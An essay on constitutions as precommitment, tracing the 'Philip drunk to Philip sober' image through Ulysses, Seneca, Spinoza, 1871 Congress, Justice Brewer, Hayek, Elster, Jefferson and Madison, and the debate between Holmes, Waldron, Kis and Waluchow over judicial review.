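# Peter Drunk and Peter Sober: Constitutions as Precommitment Against Future Passions

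## Where the comparison comes from

An old comparison likens a constitution to a rule that a people makes when sober to control itself when drunk. Sobriety stands for calm judgment and drunkenness for passion, a passing state such as anger, fear or enthusiasm that distorts or overpowers judgment. The framers, who draft and adopt the constitution, are supposed to be sober and to foresee that they or their successors will sometimes be drunk.

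The general technique is called precommitment, or self-binding. A person acts now to prevent, penalize or delay a later choice that they expect to regret, for example by handing over the car keys on arriving at a party. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) reports that many writers have seen constitutions this way, as devices that a political community uses to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely.

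Constitutions bind mainly through two legal devices, entrenchment and judicial review. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law. An amendment to the United States Constitution, for example, normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. A minority can therefore block a change that most people want. The political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, lists the justification of that power among the puzzles of constitutional government. Judicial review is the power of courts to refuse to apply laws they find unconstitutional. Rothwell (2017) gives the case of a legislature whose new law has the unforeseen effect of restricting a minority's freedom of movement. The minority can have a court nullify the law, to the extent that it conflicts with the constitution, without winning a majority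 vote.

Entrenchment and judicial review are each weak alone. A legislature that could amend the constitution by simple majority could respond to any adverse ruling by rewriting the rule. If the rule were entrenched but no court could apply it, the legislature would decide for itself whether it had complied.

### Two appeals to Philip

The comparison comes from a story about Philip II, the father of Alexander the Great, who ruled Macedon in the fourth century BC and heard his subjects' lawsuits in person. Valerius Maximus, a Roman compiler of anecdotes who wrote in the first century AD, tells of a woman who said she would appeal after Philip judged her case while he was drunk. No court stood above the king, so her appeal was to Philip, "but to Philip sober", as Wiktionary's entry *Philip drunk to Philip sober* translates the Latin. The line became a proverb that can also be used of people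 who aren't drunk. According to the same entry, which draws on a 1904 dictionary of quotations, it refers to an opponent or judge whom passion or excitement has carried too far to take a reasonable view of the case.

Another version of the story has no wine in it. In Plutarch's *Regum et imperatorum apophthegmata*, a collection of sayings of kings and commanders, Philip nearly falls asleep while hearing the case of a man named Machaetas, pays little attention and rules against him. Machaetas shouts that he appeals. Philip, furious, asks to whom, and Machaetas answers, "To you yourself, Your Majesty, if you will listen awake and attentive." Philip ends the sitting. Later, once he has calmed down, he sees that he has treated Machaetas unfairly, but he lets the judgment stand and pays the cost of it himself. Frank Cole Babbitt, who translated the collection in 1931, adds in a note that other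 ancient writers told the story about an old woman, and that the familiar appeal from drunk to sober comes from Valerius.

In both anecdotes, Philip makes a bad decision and corrects it when he is clear-headed, but only because he is willing to reconsider. Nothing obliges him to. Under a constitution, the sober party acts first and restrains the drunk party before there is a decision to complain of. The anecdotes therefore supply the idea that one mind can be in two conditions, one with a better claim to be obeyed, but not the idea of restraining anyone in advance.

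### Tying in advance

That idea dates back to Homer. In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he hears the song he does beg, and the crew keeps rowing.

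In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, when both are their captain and both give orders. One answer is that Ulysses gave the first order knowing that the second would come, and told the crew beforehand to disregard it. Once at the mast, he can't give them a comparable reason to disregard the first. This answer works because Ulysses knew in some detail what would happen to him and roughly when it would end.

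Seneca, the Roman Stoic philosopher of the first century AD, also uses the example of drink. In *On Anger* he describes people who know they hold their wine badly and tell their servants to take them away from the party. Others know how they behave when they are ill and give orders not to be obeyed then. Seneca wants people to treat anger in the same way, by calling for help while they are still of sound mind. He also praises Julius Caesar for burning letters he had found that neutrals and apparent enemies had written to his rival Pompey. Caesar's anger was normally moderate, but he preferred to avoid any chance of it.

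Burning a letter is a more reliable precaution than instructing servants, because nobody can read a burned letter, however much he later wants to, while a servant can lose his nerve or decide that his master is not that drunk. Constitutions are mostly like the servants, since other people have to carry out the instruction when the time comes.

Seneca was advising private persons, but Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, applied the idea to government in a passage that Elster quotes as an early discussion of the subject. Spinoza argues that the fundamental laws of a state are the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse to carry out a command that breaks those laws are obeying him completely. He compares them to Ulysses's comrades, who kept him at the mast despite his orders and threats, and whom he thanked afterwards. Kings do the same when they instruct their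 judges to favor no one, "not even the king himself", if he commands something against established law. The judges take the place of the crew. This is already close to judicial review, except that the judges get their instructions from the king they are meant to resist.

One of Spinoza's own examples fits the lesson poorly, because it shows that the earlier self, who makes the binding law, is not always the sober one. To show that even kings whose subjects worshipped them as gods could not repeal their laws, Spinoza cites the Persians and chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel. In that chapter, officials persuade King Darius to sign an unalterable decree against praying to anyone but himself for thirty days. Darius then learns that the decree condemns Daniel, whom he values, to the lions. He spends the rest of the day looking for a way out but finds none, and Daniel survives only because an angel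 saves him. Darius was flattered when he signed the decree and was thinking clearly later, when he wanted to be free of it.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French observer of American democracy in the 1830s, found it comic when communities tried to restrain themselves. He noticed that Americans allowed almost any licence in speech but required municipal permission to stage a play, though few of them cared for the theatre. He thought communities, like individuals, gave way to their chief passions without a thought and then carefully guarded against tastes they did not have.

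### Chains in 1871, Philip in 1893

American politicians applied the idea to their written constitution in the middle of fights. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025), a dissertation on constitutional precommitment, attributes to Senator John Potter Stockton of New Jersey the statement that constitutions are "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments", so that they may not die by a suicidal hand in their frenzy. Rothwell cites page 574 of the *Congressional Globe*, the record of debates at the time, for the first session of the 42nd Congress. That page is from the Senate's April 1871 debate on the Ku Klux Klan Act.

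The Klan was terrorising Black citizens across the South, and state governments often would not or could not stop it. The bill allowed the president to use the armed forces against such conspiracies and to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention. Representative Samuel Shellabarger of Ohio introduced it on March 28, and President Ulysses S. Grant signed it on April 20, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871*. Stockton was a Democrat, and no Democrat in Congress voted for the bill, so he was almost certainly arguing against it. He had experienced a determined majority himself in 1866, when the Senate voted 23 to 20 to unseat him in a dispute over his election. Most of the senators who voted to remove him wanted enough votes to override President Andrew Johnson's vetoes.

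Some Republicans opposed the bill too. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints part of the debate, starting one page after the one Rothwell cites. The excerpt begins with a speech by Lyman Trumbull of Illinois, who had been a leading supporter of the Civil Rights Act of 1866. Trumbull argued that the Constitution left the protection of persons and property to the states, and that the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, had not changed this at all. The Constitution allowed the suspension of habeas corpus only in rebellion or invasion. He also complained that the bill was worded so loosely that it would cover the women of an Iowa village who banded together to keep a liquor shop from opening. Matthew Carpenter of Wisconsin answered that the amendment had brought about a revolution and given Congress an affirmative power to protect the rights of citizens.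 Henry Wilson of Massachusetts said that in several states life, liberty and property had not been safe for a single hour of the century.

Outside Congress, Harper's Weekly sympathised with the Klan's victims but made an argument close to the one about chains. Its editorial of April 15 observed that great crimes make people demand "instant vengeance". The editorial argued that the country should therefore keep to the plain conditions of its fundamental law, and pass an explicit constitutional amendment if it wanted so large a change in the Union.

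Applying the comparison to this debate requires deciding who was drunk. The bill's opponents could say that Congress was in a frenzy, while its supporters could say the same of the night riders. It was also unclear whether the sober decision was the Constitution of 1787 or an amendment that the country had adopted three years earlier by the entrenched procedure. The Constitution did restrain Congress as the bill's opponents wanted, but the people who lost protection as a result had not been in a frenzy. Prosecutions under the act had severely weakened the Klan in South Carolina before the Supreme Court narrowed federal power to punish private violence and, in *United States v. Harris* (1883), struck down the act's criminal penalties for conspirators.

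Ten years later, David J. Brewer, a justice of the Supreme Court since 1890, named Philip again in an address to the New York bar association at Albany. He spoke in 1893, shortly after the bloody Homestead strike at a Pennsylvania steel mill. In the text that Gillman and colleagues reprint, he warned of a movement that used the mere force of numbers to reduce the protection of private property. As part of this movement, labour organisations tried to control the uses of capital, and legislatures regulated what owners could charge for the use of property that served the public. Brewer thought it an unvarying law that a few people hold a nation's wealth, and he considered security in its possession the chief purpose of government.

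He answered the objection that such protection thwarts the will of the people by saying that written constitutions exist for the sake of their restraints. He called them "rules prescribed by Philip sober to control Philip drunk" and said that they generally are, and always ought to be, formed in times free from excitement. That last remark combines a historical claim with a wish, and only the historical claim could be evidence that any actual framers were sober.

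Brewer then turned to the courts. He argued that when a minority complains that the majority has broken the rules, the tribunal that decides should be influenced as little as possible by either side, and that the nation's salvation depended on an independent and vigorous judiciary. His argument joined the two halves of the tradition. The people bind themselves beforehand, as Ulysses did, and the injured party can still appeal afterwards, as Machaetas did, though to a judge instead of to Philip.

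But the conduct Brewer wanted to restrain does not look much like drunkenness. A majority that wants lower railway charges may want them for years, calmly and after full debate. Brewer spoke of the greedy hand of the many, and greed can be lasting as easily as it can be brief. By calling the majority drunk, he could treat a lasting conflict over property as a loss of self-control. Two years later he wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *In re Debs*, which upheld the federal government's actions to break up the Pullman railway strike.

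### From Philip to Peter

Modern writers on constitutions often call the drinker Peter. Brewer still used Philip in 1893, so the name probably changed later, but it is uncertain who changed it. Rothwell credits the picture of Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk to Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist who published *The Constitution of Liberty* in 1960. In the words Rothwell quotes, Hayek describes a constitution as subordinating immediate objectives to long-term ones, but he doesn't mention Peter or drink. He may have used the name elsewhere, or later readers may have added it when summarising him.

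Replacing Philip with Peter changes the comparison a little. Philip was a king, and his subjects suffered from his bad judgments. Peter has no subjects, so the comparison is now about a man who protects himself from himself, and it no longer includes the litigant who had to live with the verdict.

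## The case for a people binding itself

Hayek mentions the comparison with drink in *The Constitution of Liberty*, but he disliked it. One paragraph before the words that Rothwell quotes, he says that people often use the phrase "appeal from the people drunk to the people sober" about constitutions, and that its levity has probably done more to obscure the issues than to clarify them. He doesn't name Peter there. The name probably comes from Holmes's 1988 summary of Hayek's view.

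Hayek complained that the phrase covers only part of the problem. He accepted that giving passions time to cool could sometimes be very important, but he thought that people also decide badly when they are calm. Nobody can work out all the probable effects of a measure, and people give too much weight to what they want at the moment. They therefore break rules that they would like everyone to keep. They can decide with some consistency only by submitting to general principles, regardless of their immediate needs.

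Hayek's model was the courtroom, where a judge who pities a debtor must still apply the law of contract, because people want judges to decide particular cases by general rules. He thought the more general principles of a constitution should bind a legislature in the same way when it makes particular laws. Part of the benefit comes from stating the principle openly. A legislature may find it easy to take one landowner's property for a fine purpose, but harder to announce the general conditions under which it may take anyone's. Hayek expected some benefit even if the legislature only had to announce those conditions to itself, and more if a separate body had to approve any change, by a procedure slow enough for people to see the immediate aim in proportion.

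One majority lays down long-term principles that limit the means a later, temporary majority can use. Hayek thought only a demagogue could call this antidemocratic. Members of today's majority may be in the minority tomorrow, and they can protect themselves only by giving up measures they wouldn't want others to use on them.

This argument also applies to the calm and lasting majority that worried Brewer. But the framers have limited minds too, so Hayek needs a reason to trust their principles over a later majority's judgment. He preferred "proved principles" to improvised solutions, which supports keeping old, tested rules more than entrenching new ones. By his own account, some of the rights in the early American state constitutions were drafted hastily, with the disputes of the day in mind.

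Hayek also says that the worst judicial review can do is delay a change until the constitution-making body has reconsidered the principle. Judging by his own history of the Supreme Court, that delay can be long. Late in the nineteenth century the Court began to use the Constitution's guarantee of "due process of law" to judge whether legislation was reasonable. Over the next fifty years it used that guarantee to build a body of law on government control of the economy. Hayek thought the Court had clearly overstepped its role. Many people who wanted the laws it struck down must have died before it retreated in 1937.

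### Weak, and aware of it

Hayek reasoned from the judge to the legislature, while Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), started from a single person. Ulysses was not fully rational, since a fully rational man would not need to be tied to the mast, but he wasn't helpless. Elster described his predicament as "being weak and knowing it", and wanted a theory of the indirect methods such a person can use to still do what is rational.

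According to Rothwell, Elster offered conditions for self-binding instead of a finished definition. The main condition is that people carry out one decision in order to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. A smoker who stops buying cigarettes so as not to smoke tomorrow meets this condition, but one who leaves the packet at home by accident doesn't, although neither of them smokes.

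Elster added four more conditions. The act must remove at least one earlier option. It must set up some process in the outside world, because a resolution relies on the same will that has failed before. Binding oneself must also meet less resistance than the later decision would have met without the bond, or a weak person would fail at the binding too. Finally, the person must bind himself by doing something, not by failing to do something.

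A bond can meet the condition about options without being irreversible. In one of Elster's examples, a smoker tells his friends that he is giving up. He can still smoke, but not without sarcastic comments. A constitutional rule that needs a two-thirds vote to change works in the same way, since it can still be repealed, but not by a bare majority.

A framer has a reason to bind later generations only if he expects them to have wishes that he thinks they should not act on. The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, contrasts two hotel guests who both know they will want to watch the late film. One makes sure the room has a television, and the other asks for a room without one. The first treats his later wish as his own and provides for it, as people normally do, while the second wants to frustrate it. A framer who expects his grandchildren to want different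 taxes because they will live in a different economy is like the first guest, and has no reason to bind them.

Schelling's examples of passion include anger, revenge, patriotism and religious fervour, which temporarily let a few values dominate all others. He also asks whether a majority of voters may outlaw cigarettes nationwide to discipline themselves. He doubts his own impartiality on such questions because he writes only when he is awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented." Framers have the same advantage over the people they expect to be overcome by passion.

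Elster extended his argument from persons to states briefly and tentatively. He thought that a direct democracy, in which citizens vote on everything or can recall their representatives at any time, would keep reversing its own plans. Periodic elections could be seen as a way for voters to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness, since they give up the power to dismiss a government the moment it annoys them. But fixed dates tempt politicians to put unpopular measures at the start of a term and popular ones at the end. Elster took up a suggestion by the economist Assar Lindbeck that elections should come at random intervals, which would bind politicians as well as voters. He later called his interpretation of elections a mistake.

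### What a bond is worth

Whether a bond is worth having depends on how often passion strikes and how much harm the bond does when it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five attempts to change a constitutional rule springs from passion, and that the other four are considered and would do good. Yielding to a passion does the community 100 units of harm, while blocking a considered change does 10.

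Without a bond, every attempt succeeds, and one in five loses the community 100, so the expected loss per attempt is 20. An absolute bar stops every attempt, which loses the community 10 in four cases out of five, or 8 on average. The bar is the better arrangement even though it gives the wrong result four times out of five, because each wrong result loses only 10, while each harmful attempt it stops would have lost 100.

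A delay is a milder device than a bar. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, lists both, along with keeping oneself from knowing that an option exists. Suppose that a delay outlasts nine passions in ten and does 1 unit of harm for each considered change it holds up. The average harm per attempt is 2 units from the passions that outlast the delay and 0.8 from the waiting.

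| Arrangement | Loss from passion | Loss from considered changes | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Absolute bar | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delay | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

If *p* is the share of attempts that spring from passion, the bar beats having no bond when 100*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one in eleven. The delay does better than the bar until passion drives nine attempts in nineteen, or nearly half. The delay also doesn't require anyone to decide which attempts are passionate, because everyone has to wait, and attempts driven by passions that fade in the meantime are dropped.

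These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the delay outlasted only half of the passions, the expected loss would be 10.8, and the absolute bar would be the better choice. If one attempt in five is made in passion, a delay has to outlast at least 64 per cent of passions to match the bar. Delay is therefore a good remedy for a panic that fades within weeks, but not for a hatred that lasts for decades.

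The harm from blocking a considered change matters just as much. If that harm were also 100, the bar would cause an average harm of 80 per attempt, and having no bond would cause 20. Stockton and Trumbull could treat restraint in 1871 as the cautious course only by giving little weight to the harm of leaving the Klan's victims without federal protection.

### One generation and the next

The example adds up gains and losses as if they all fell on one community. Over a long period, though, one group imposes the constraint and another bears the losses. This creates the paradox of democratic precommitment, in which a people that is supposed to govern itself does so partly by limiting what it or its successors may later decide. Holmes opens his 1988 chapter with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future, then asks how the consent of the governed can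 be reconciled with a convention that pre-empts their later consent.

The British politician Edmund Burke argued that the Parliament of 1688 had bound the English and their posterity forever to the royal succession it settled. Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it, and he called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. He still held that old laws remain in force until repealed, because he took the living's failure to repeal them as consent.

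Thomas Jefferson had gone further two years earlier. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and remarked that nobody on either side of the Atlantic seemed to have raised the question. He held that the earth belongs to the living in usufruct, meaning that they may use it and take its produce without owning it. He argued that the dead have no rights over it, so their laws should die with them. He concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and that enforcing it for longer is an act of force (*Jefferson and Madison Letters*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2025).

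Jefferson derived his 19-year limit on laws from mortality tables. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later, the average remaining lifespan for people who reached that age. Such a generation could bind itself for 34 years. Real generations overlap, so he then calculated how long it would take for most of the adults alive on a given date to die. He got 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, the majority that made the law no longer exists. He applied the same limit to public debts.

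Jefferson also answered the argument Paine would later make, that people consent to a law by leaving it unrepealed. He wrote that the power to repeal a law is not equivalent to an expiry date, because no government is so well designed that a majority can always get its way fairly and without obstruction. Entrenchment strengthens his point. If sixty per cent of a country wants to change a rule but change requires two-thirds, the rule's survival is hardly a sign that people have consented to it.

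James Madison, who had done much to shape the new Constitution, replied in February 1790 with practical objections and one objection of principle. A government that ended on a fixed date might leave an interval with no government. Frequent revision would encourage factions and deprive the constitution of the respect that comes with age. The living inherit improvements along with debts. The United States had borrowed to win its independence, largely for the benefit of people not yet born, and nineteen years might be too short to repay the money.

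Madison also had an objection of principle. According to History News Network, he could find no law of nature that entitled a majority to bind everyone else. Majority rule rests on an agreement, which nearly everyone inherits instead of making. If only express consent counted, each person who came of age would have to consent to majority rule before any vote could bind them. Madison therefore thought that society had to rely on tacit assent, which people give by not objecting. Tacit assent is a weak justification for any particular entrenched rule, for the reason Jefferson gave. But Madison's argument also raised a difficulty for Jefferson, whose nineteen-year limit relied on the will of a majority that drew its authority from an inherited rule.

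Elster wrote in 1979 that each generation wants to bind its successors while remaining free of its predecessors. He concluded that later generations have no obligation to feel bound and no right to bind those who follow.

### Rules that make decisions possible

Holmes rejected Jefferson's assumption that a generation can already make decisions and that old laws only get in its way. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, the philosopher Kis (2009) reconstructs Holmes's argument, which begins with a crowd.

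A thousand strangers may each have an opinion about whether to build a bridge, but they cannot decide as a group until they know who may vote, who puts the question and how many votes are enough. They could vote on those matters too, but they would need a rule for that vote, and then a rule for choosing that rule. The regress stops only when they accept some procedure that they did not choose by vote, and until then there is no "will of the people" for a constitution to frustrate.

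A procedure must also be protected from being reopened by anyone at any time. Suppose six hundred of the strangers vote for the bridge, and the other four hundred say that so large a project needs two-thirds. If the procedure is still open to dispute, the vote has settled nothing. Holmes concludes that framers who want later generations to be able to act together must make the procedure hard to revise. The restriction gives those generations the power, which they would otherwise lack, to pass laws, replace their rulers and, by the prescribed route, change the procedure itself. Under Jefferson's plan, once the constitution expired, nobody would have the authority to call a convention or count the votes for a new one.

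Holmes, in *Can Constitutions Think?*, gives older examples of restrictions that create power. One is Machiavelli's observation that drill and discipline turn a rabble into an army. Each soldier has less freedom to move, but together they can do what none could do alone. Rules of royal succession stopped a king from choosing his heir, but they spared the ruling families some of the wars that might have followed his death. Holmes argues more generally in *Passions and Constraint* (1995) that limited government can be more powerful than unlimited government. A law-journal review of the book notes that he bases his account of self-binding on the sixteenth-century French writer Jean Bodin. Bodin was an absolutist, so he had no wish to weaken the king.

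Holmes's argument does not depend on passion. Even if the strangers in the field are all calm, well informed and concerned for the common good, they still need a rule for counting votes. Without a settled procedure, nobody could make a valid change to the rules. In the invented figures, by contrast, every bond has only drawbacks if the share of passionate attempts falls to zero.

However, the argument covers fewer rules than defenders of constitutions usually want to protect. It applies well to voting rules, terms of office and the succession of governments. It can be stretched to cover free speech and the right to form an opposition, since voters can hardly judge a government if they may not hear its critics. It does not support Brewer's protection of concentrated wealth, because a people can decide perfectly well without that protection. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron denies that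 settling a procedure counts as precommitment at all.

The argument also doesn't determine how hard a procedure should be to change. People can treat a rule as settled even though a simple majority could alter it. Britain's Parliament can change the election laws by ordinary vote, yet British governments still take and leave office peacefully. Hayek cites a finding that six of the American constitutions of the revolutionary period let the legislature amend them by ordinary legislation. He complained that the state legislatures of that time came close to claiming unlimited power, not that they were unable to reach decisions.

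## The objection from disagreement, and the replies

Waldron sets out his objections in "Disagreement and Precommitment", chapter 12 of *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He accepts that a person can bind himself, and that Ulysses stays in charge of his own life while tied to the mast. But he denies that a people does anything similar when it entrenches a bill of rights and lets judges enforce it. He wrote that anyone who thinks the two cases are alike "is an idiot", a remark Rothwell quotes.

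Holmes argued that strangers need a voting rule before they can decide anything together. In Kis's account of the chapter, Waldron replies that adopting such a rule isn't precommitment. Ulysses had himself tied up to prevent one particular act, swimming to the Sirens, but a crowd that adopts majority voting doesn't rule out any particular decision. It can vote to build a bridge or not to, and either decision is valid if it follows the procedure. Waldron reserves the word "precommitment" for people who make themselves unable to take a particular decision or to act on it. A constitutional ban on censorship does that to a legislature, so it needs a different defence from the one Holmes gave for voting rules.

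Defenders of such bans often say the bans protect a people from its own panics. Waldron replies that panics are brief. A community that fears them can make its legislature wait and vote again, which leaves the final decision with the majority. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them. Judging by the invented figures for delay, this works only if the passion fades before the delay ends. Still, a fear of brief panics is a poor reason for a rule that lasts for centuries and needs two-thirds majorities to change.

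A framer might answer that he fears something more lasting, a majority that wants to crush a minority. Waldron calls this the "predatory view of human nature" and finds it presumptuous, as well as odd in people who believe in rights. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay on his book, explains that for Waldron, crediting people with rights means trusting them to think morally and look beyond their own interests. Framers who entrench a list of rights express that trust but don't trust the same people to decide what the rights mean.

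### Bridget's library

Waldron's main objection is that most political conflict has nothing to do with lost self-control. He imagines a woman, Bridget, torn between religious views. She settles on faith in a personal God, locks up the books that might shake it, and gives a friend the keys with orders never to return them. Some months later she begins to doubt and asks for the keys.

A friend holding a drunk man's car keys can refuse to return them because he knows the man will thank him in the morning. Bridget's friend can't give this reason, because Bridget is sober, has thought again, and may never go back to her earlier opinion. If he keeps the keys, he takes sides between two views that she has held equally seriously.

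Waldron thinks a people with an entrenched constitution is usually in Bridget's position. Citizens disagree in good faith, for decades, about questions like capital punishment. When a later majority rejects what the framers believed, the balance of opinion has changed, but that doesn't mean the framers' majority was the community's true voice or that the later one is acting in a fit of madness. Anyone who calls the later majority drunk assumes it is wrong, which is the question in dispute.

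Waldron doubts that there are objective moral truths, but he says that his argument doesn't depend on whether moral questions have right answers. Scientists largely share a method for settling their disagreements, while people who disagree about justice don't. Even if moral truths exist, a judge can only impose an opinion about what they are. Waldron therefore gives priority to each person's right to take part in the decision, which he calls "the right of rights". A vote in a legislature shows which side won without requiring the losers to pretend that they were mistaken.

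The argument does require the disagreement to be reasonable. Estlund points out in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement* that Waldron's claim that reasonable disagreement is pervasive is partly a moral one. One can therefore contest it case by case. The Klan's night riders disagreed with Congress about the rights of Black citizens, but few people would now call their view reasonable. Waldron later stated the limits of his case more openly in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), which rests it on four assumptions about a society's democratic institutions, its courts, its commitment to rights and its disagreement over what those rights are. He discusses separately the societies that don't meet these assumptions. The Southern states of 1871 would not have met them, because terror kept Black citizens from voting.

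### Judges and the crew

Waldron also denies that judges resemble Ulysses's crew. The crew had an exact order to keep him tied up until the ship had passed the island. They added no opinion of their own, so Ulysses still directed events through them even while he begged for release.

Constitutions give judges phrases like "due process" and "cruel and unusual punishment". A judge deciding whether a method of execution is cruel has to work out an answer that the phrase doesn't contain. If Ulysses had told his crew to stop him from doing anything unwise and left them to decide what that included, he would have handed them command of the ship. Spinoza's kings came closer to the original story when they told their judges to favor no one, though even that order leaves a judge much to decide.

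### Kis's reply

Kis accepts that a people differs from Ulysses in both these ways. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that citizens are public-spirited, provided that the same is assumed of officials. But he thinks Waldron's objections prove too much, because they also count against legislation by elected representatives, which Waldron defends.

Representatives are a tiny fraction of the citizens, and a majority of representatives may vote for a law that most citizens oppose. They also take no binding orders from voters and are supposed to follow their own convictions. If disagreement and independent judgment make judicial review incompatible with self-government, they make parliaments incompatible with it too. Rousseau accepted that conclusion, holding that a people that leaves lawmaking to representatives has put itself into servitude.

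Waldron could answer that voters can dismiss their representatives but not their judges. This is a good reply, but by making it Waldron would concede that an agent who uses his own judgment can still be under someone's control. Kis builds his own theory on that concession.

Kis starts by separating two ideas that the story of Ulysses combines. Cognitive asymmetry is the assumption that the self that binds thinks clearly and the self that is bound does not. Epistemic asymmetry means that one decision procedure is more likely than another to reach correct decisions. Ulysses's orders were more reliable than his later pleas because he was sane when he gave them, but Kis argues that one procedure can be more reliable than another even when everyone involved is sane throughout.

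This lets him answer Waldron's point about voting rules. If all procedures were equally reliable, choosing one would only settle how to decide. But if one is less reliable, a people that commits itself to a better one deliberately rules out the mistakes the worse one would have allowed, even though it can't list them in advance.

When people disagree about which decisions are correct, it is hard to show that one procedure is more reliable than another. Kis therefore looks for evidence that doesn't depend on judging particular decisions, and tests this approach by comparing parliaments with referendums. A theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet seems to favour referendums. If a question has one right answer, and each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of finding it, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001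 more than 99.9 per cent.

Kis objects that each voter's chance of being right won't stay at 55 per cent as the electorate grows. Information is worth something to a voter only if it corrects her vote and her vote then decides the result. Among millions of voters, her chance of deciding the result is close to zero, so it makes sense for her to spend her time on other things. The mistakes of uninformed voters would cancel out if they were random, but they often lean the same way. Taxpayers who don't see the whole tax bill underestimate what public services cost, and most people know little about the lives of minorities they never meet. If each voter's chance of being right drops to 45 per cent, the theorem works in reverse, and the majority in an electorate of 1,001 will be wrong more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

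Representatives have better reasons to inform themselves. Public affairs are their job, they can buy expert advice with public money, and one vote in an assembly has a real chance of mattering. They can hold a structured debate, which a population of millions can't. Because they compete for office, they also have a motive to listen to groups that don't usually support them.

Kis still has to explain how citizens govern themselves through representatives who don't take orders from them. He doesn't think equal treatment is enough. He imagines a voting machine that sometimes, at random, counts every yes as a no and every no as a yes. It treats all voters alike, but they would be right to feel insulted, because it ignores what they meant. Citizens need some real influence on the outcome. Orders given in advance would defeat the purpose of choosing better-informed agents, so Kis has voters exercise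 control afterwards. They can remove representatives at the next election, and the representatives know this while in office.

Kis also bases his argument for judges on the threat of removal. A party may give in to a popular belief it is convinced is mistaken, because it sincerely thinks its rivals would do more harm in government. Kis can tolerate an occasional bad policy that results. But if the mistake violates someone's rights, the community is no longer treating that person as an equal, and on Kis's view it is to that extent no longer governing itself. Judges don't face this pressure, because they have no election to lose. One person can bring a case however few allies she has, and the court has to hear her arguments and the replies to them.

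Control over judges comes from the power to overrule them. A large and lasting coalition can amend the constitution. An ordinary majority can pass a revised version of a law the court struck down, which may lead the judges to reconsider.

| Case | Who accepts a limit | Why that party may go wrong | How it controls the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | Ulysses | The song takes away his judgment | Exact orders beforehand |
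| Elected legislature | Citizens | Each has little reason to become informed | Elections afterwards |
| Judicial review | The legislature | Elections reward giving in to mistaken beliefs | Amendments and revised laws |

Kis shows that a people can disagree in good faith and still have a reason to entrench some principles. He is less convincing on whether courts are the more reliable institution, and Waldron had already raised a difficulty about this. According to *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights*, Waldron notes that people also disagree about how best to reason about rights. They disagree about whether to trust those with a stake in the decision or those without one, and about whether scholars should decide or would distort the question. People who disagree in these ways will also disagree about which institution is most reliable, so telling them to choose that institution does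 not settle the matter.

Kis's evidence about incentives is more neutral than a list of correct verdicts would be. But someone who believes the fear of voters keeps legislators honest will take the same evidence as a reason to distrust judges. Kis himself says the question is ultimately empirical and needs testing over long periods in many democracies.

Kis's defence also doesn't cover every constitution. He wants amendment to be difficult but possible for a broad, lasting coalition. Canadian legislatures have an easier route, since they can override some constitutional rights for five years at a time and can renew the override. The American procedure, under which the legislatures of thirteen states can block an amendment by doing nothing, may well be too demanding to count as control in Kis's sense.

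Kis also has to give up most of the original comparison between Peter drunk and Peter sober, because his theory doesn't require the framers to be calmer than their successors. If courts make fewer mistakes about rights, that is a reason to have them whether the framers acted after long reflection or in fear. Kis would apply similar reasoning to international human rights courts, which several peoples set up together. His argument is little use to Brewer, who would have to show that regulating railway charges denies the owners equal standing as citizens.

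### Opinions and commitments

In *Constitutions as Living Trees: An Idiot Defends* (2005), the Canadian legal philosopher Wil Waluchow tried to defend the drinker analogy. He wrote that there is considerable truth in the Ulysses metaphor despite deep disagreement about what rights require. He thinks that responsible people can recognise the limits of their own judgment and welcome review by others whom those limits affect less, without having to think of themselves as predators.

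In a later book, *A Common Law Theory of Judicial Review* (2007), Waluchow separates a community's moral opinions from its true moral commitments. Stoljar (2009), in *Waluchow on Moral Opinions and Moral Commitments*, explains the distinction through Waluchow's examples. In one, a drunk man demands to drive himself home, although he knows the risks and knows that drunk driving goes against his deepest convictions. Waluchow calls the man's wish inauthentic. An authentic wish must be sincerely expressed, based on adequate knowledge, and consistent with the person's basic beliefs and settled preferences. The man's wish fails the last condition, so his friends can take his keys in the name of his own values.

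Waluchow then imagines a democracy called Demos, which has a small minority, the Venusians, who speak only their own language. The majority wants to ban that language. Its reason might be convenience, prejudice, or the kind of fear that led to the internment of Japanese people during the Second World War. But Demos is committed to treating all its members as moral equals. Waluchow concludes that an elected representative may set the majority's wish aside as inauthentic, and that judges may do the same.

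If he is right, he has answered Waldron on both disagreement and judging. A conflict between the majority and the court may really be one between what the community wants at the moment and what it believes, and a judge who enforces the belief isn't imposing a private opinion.

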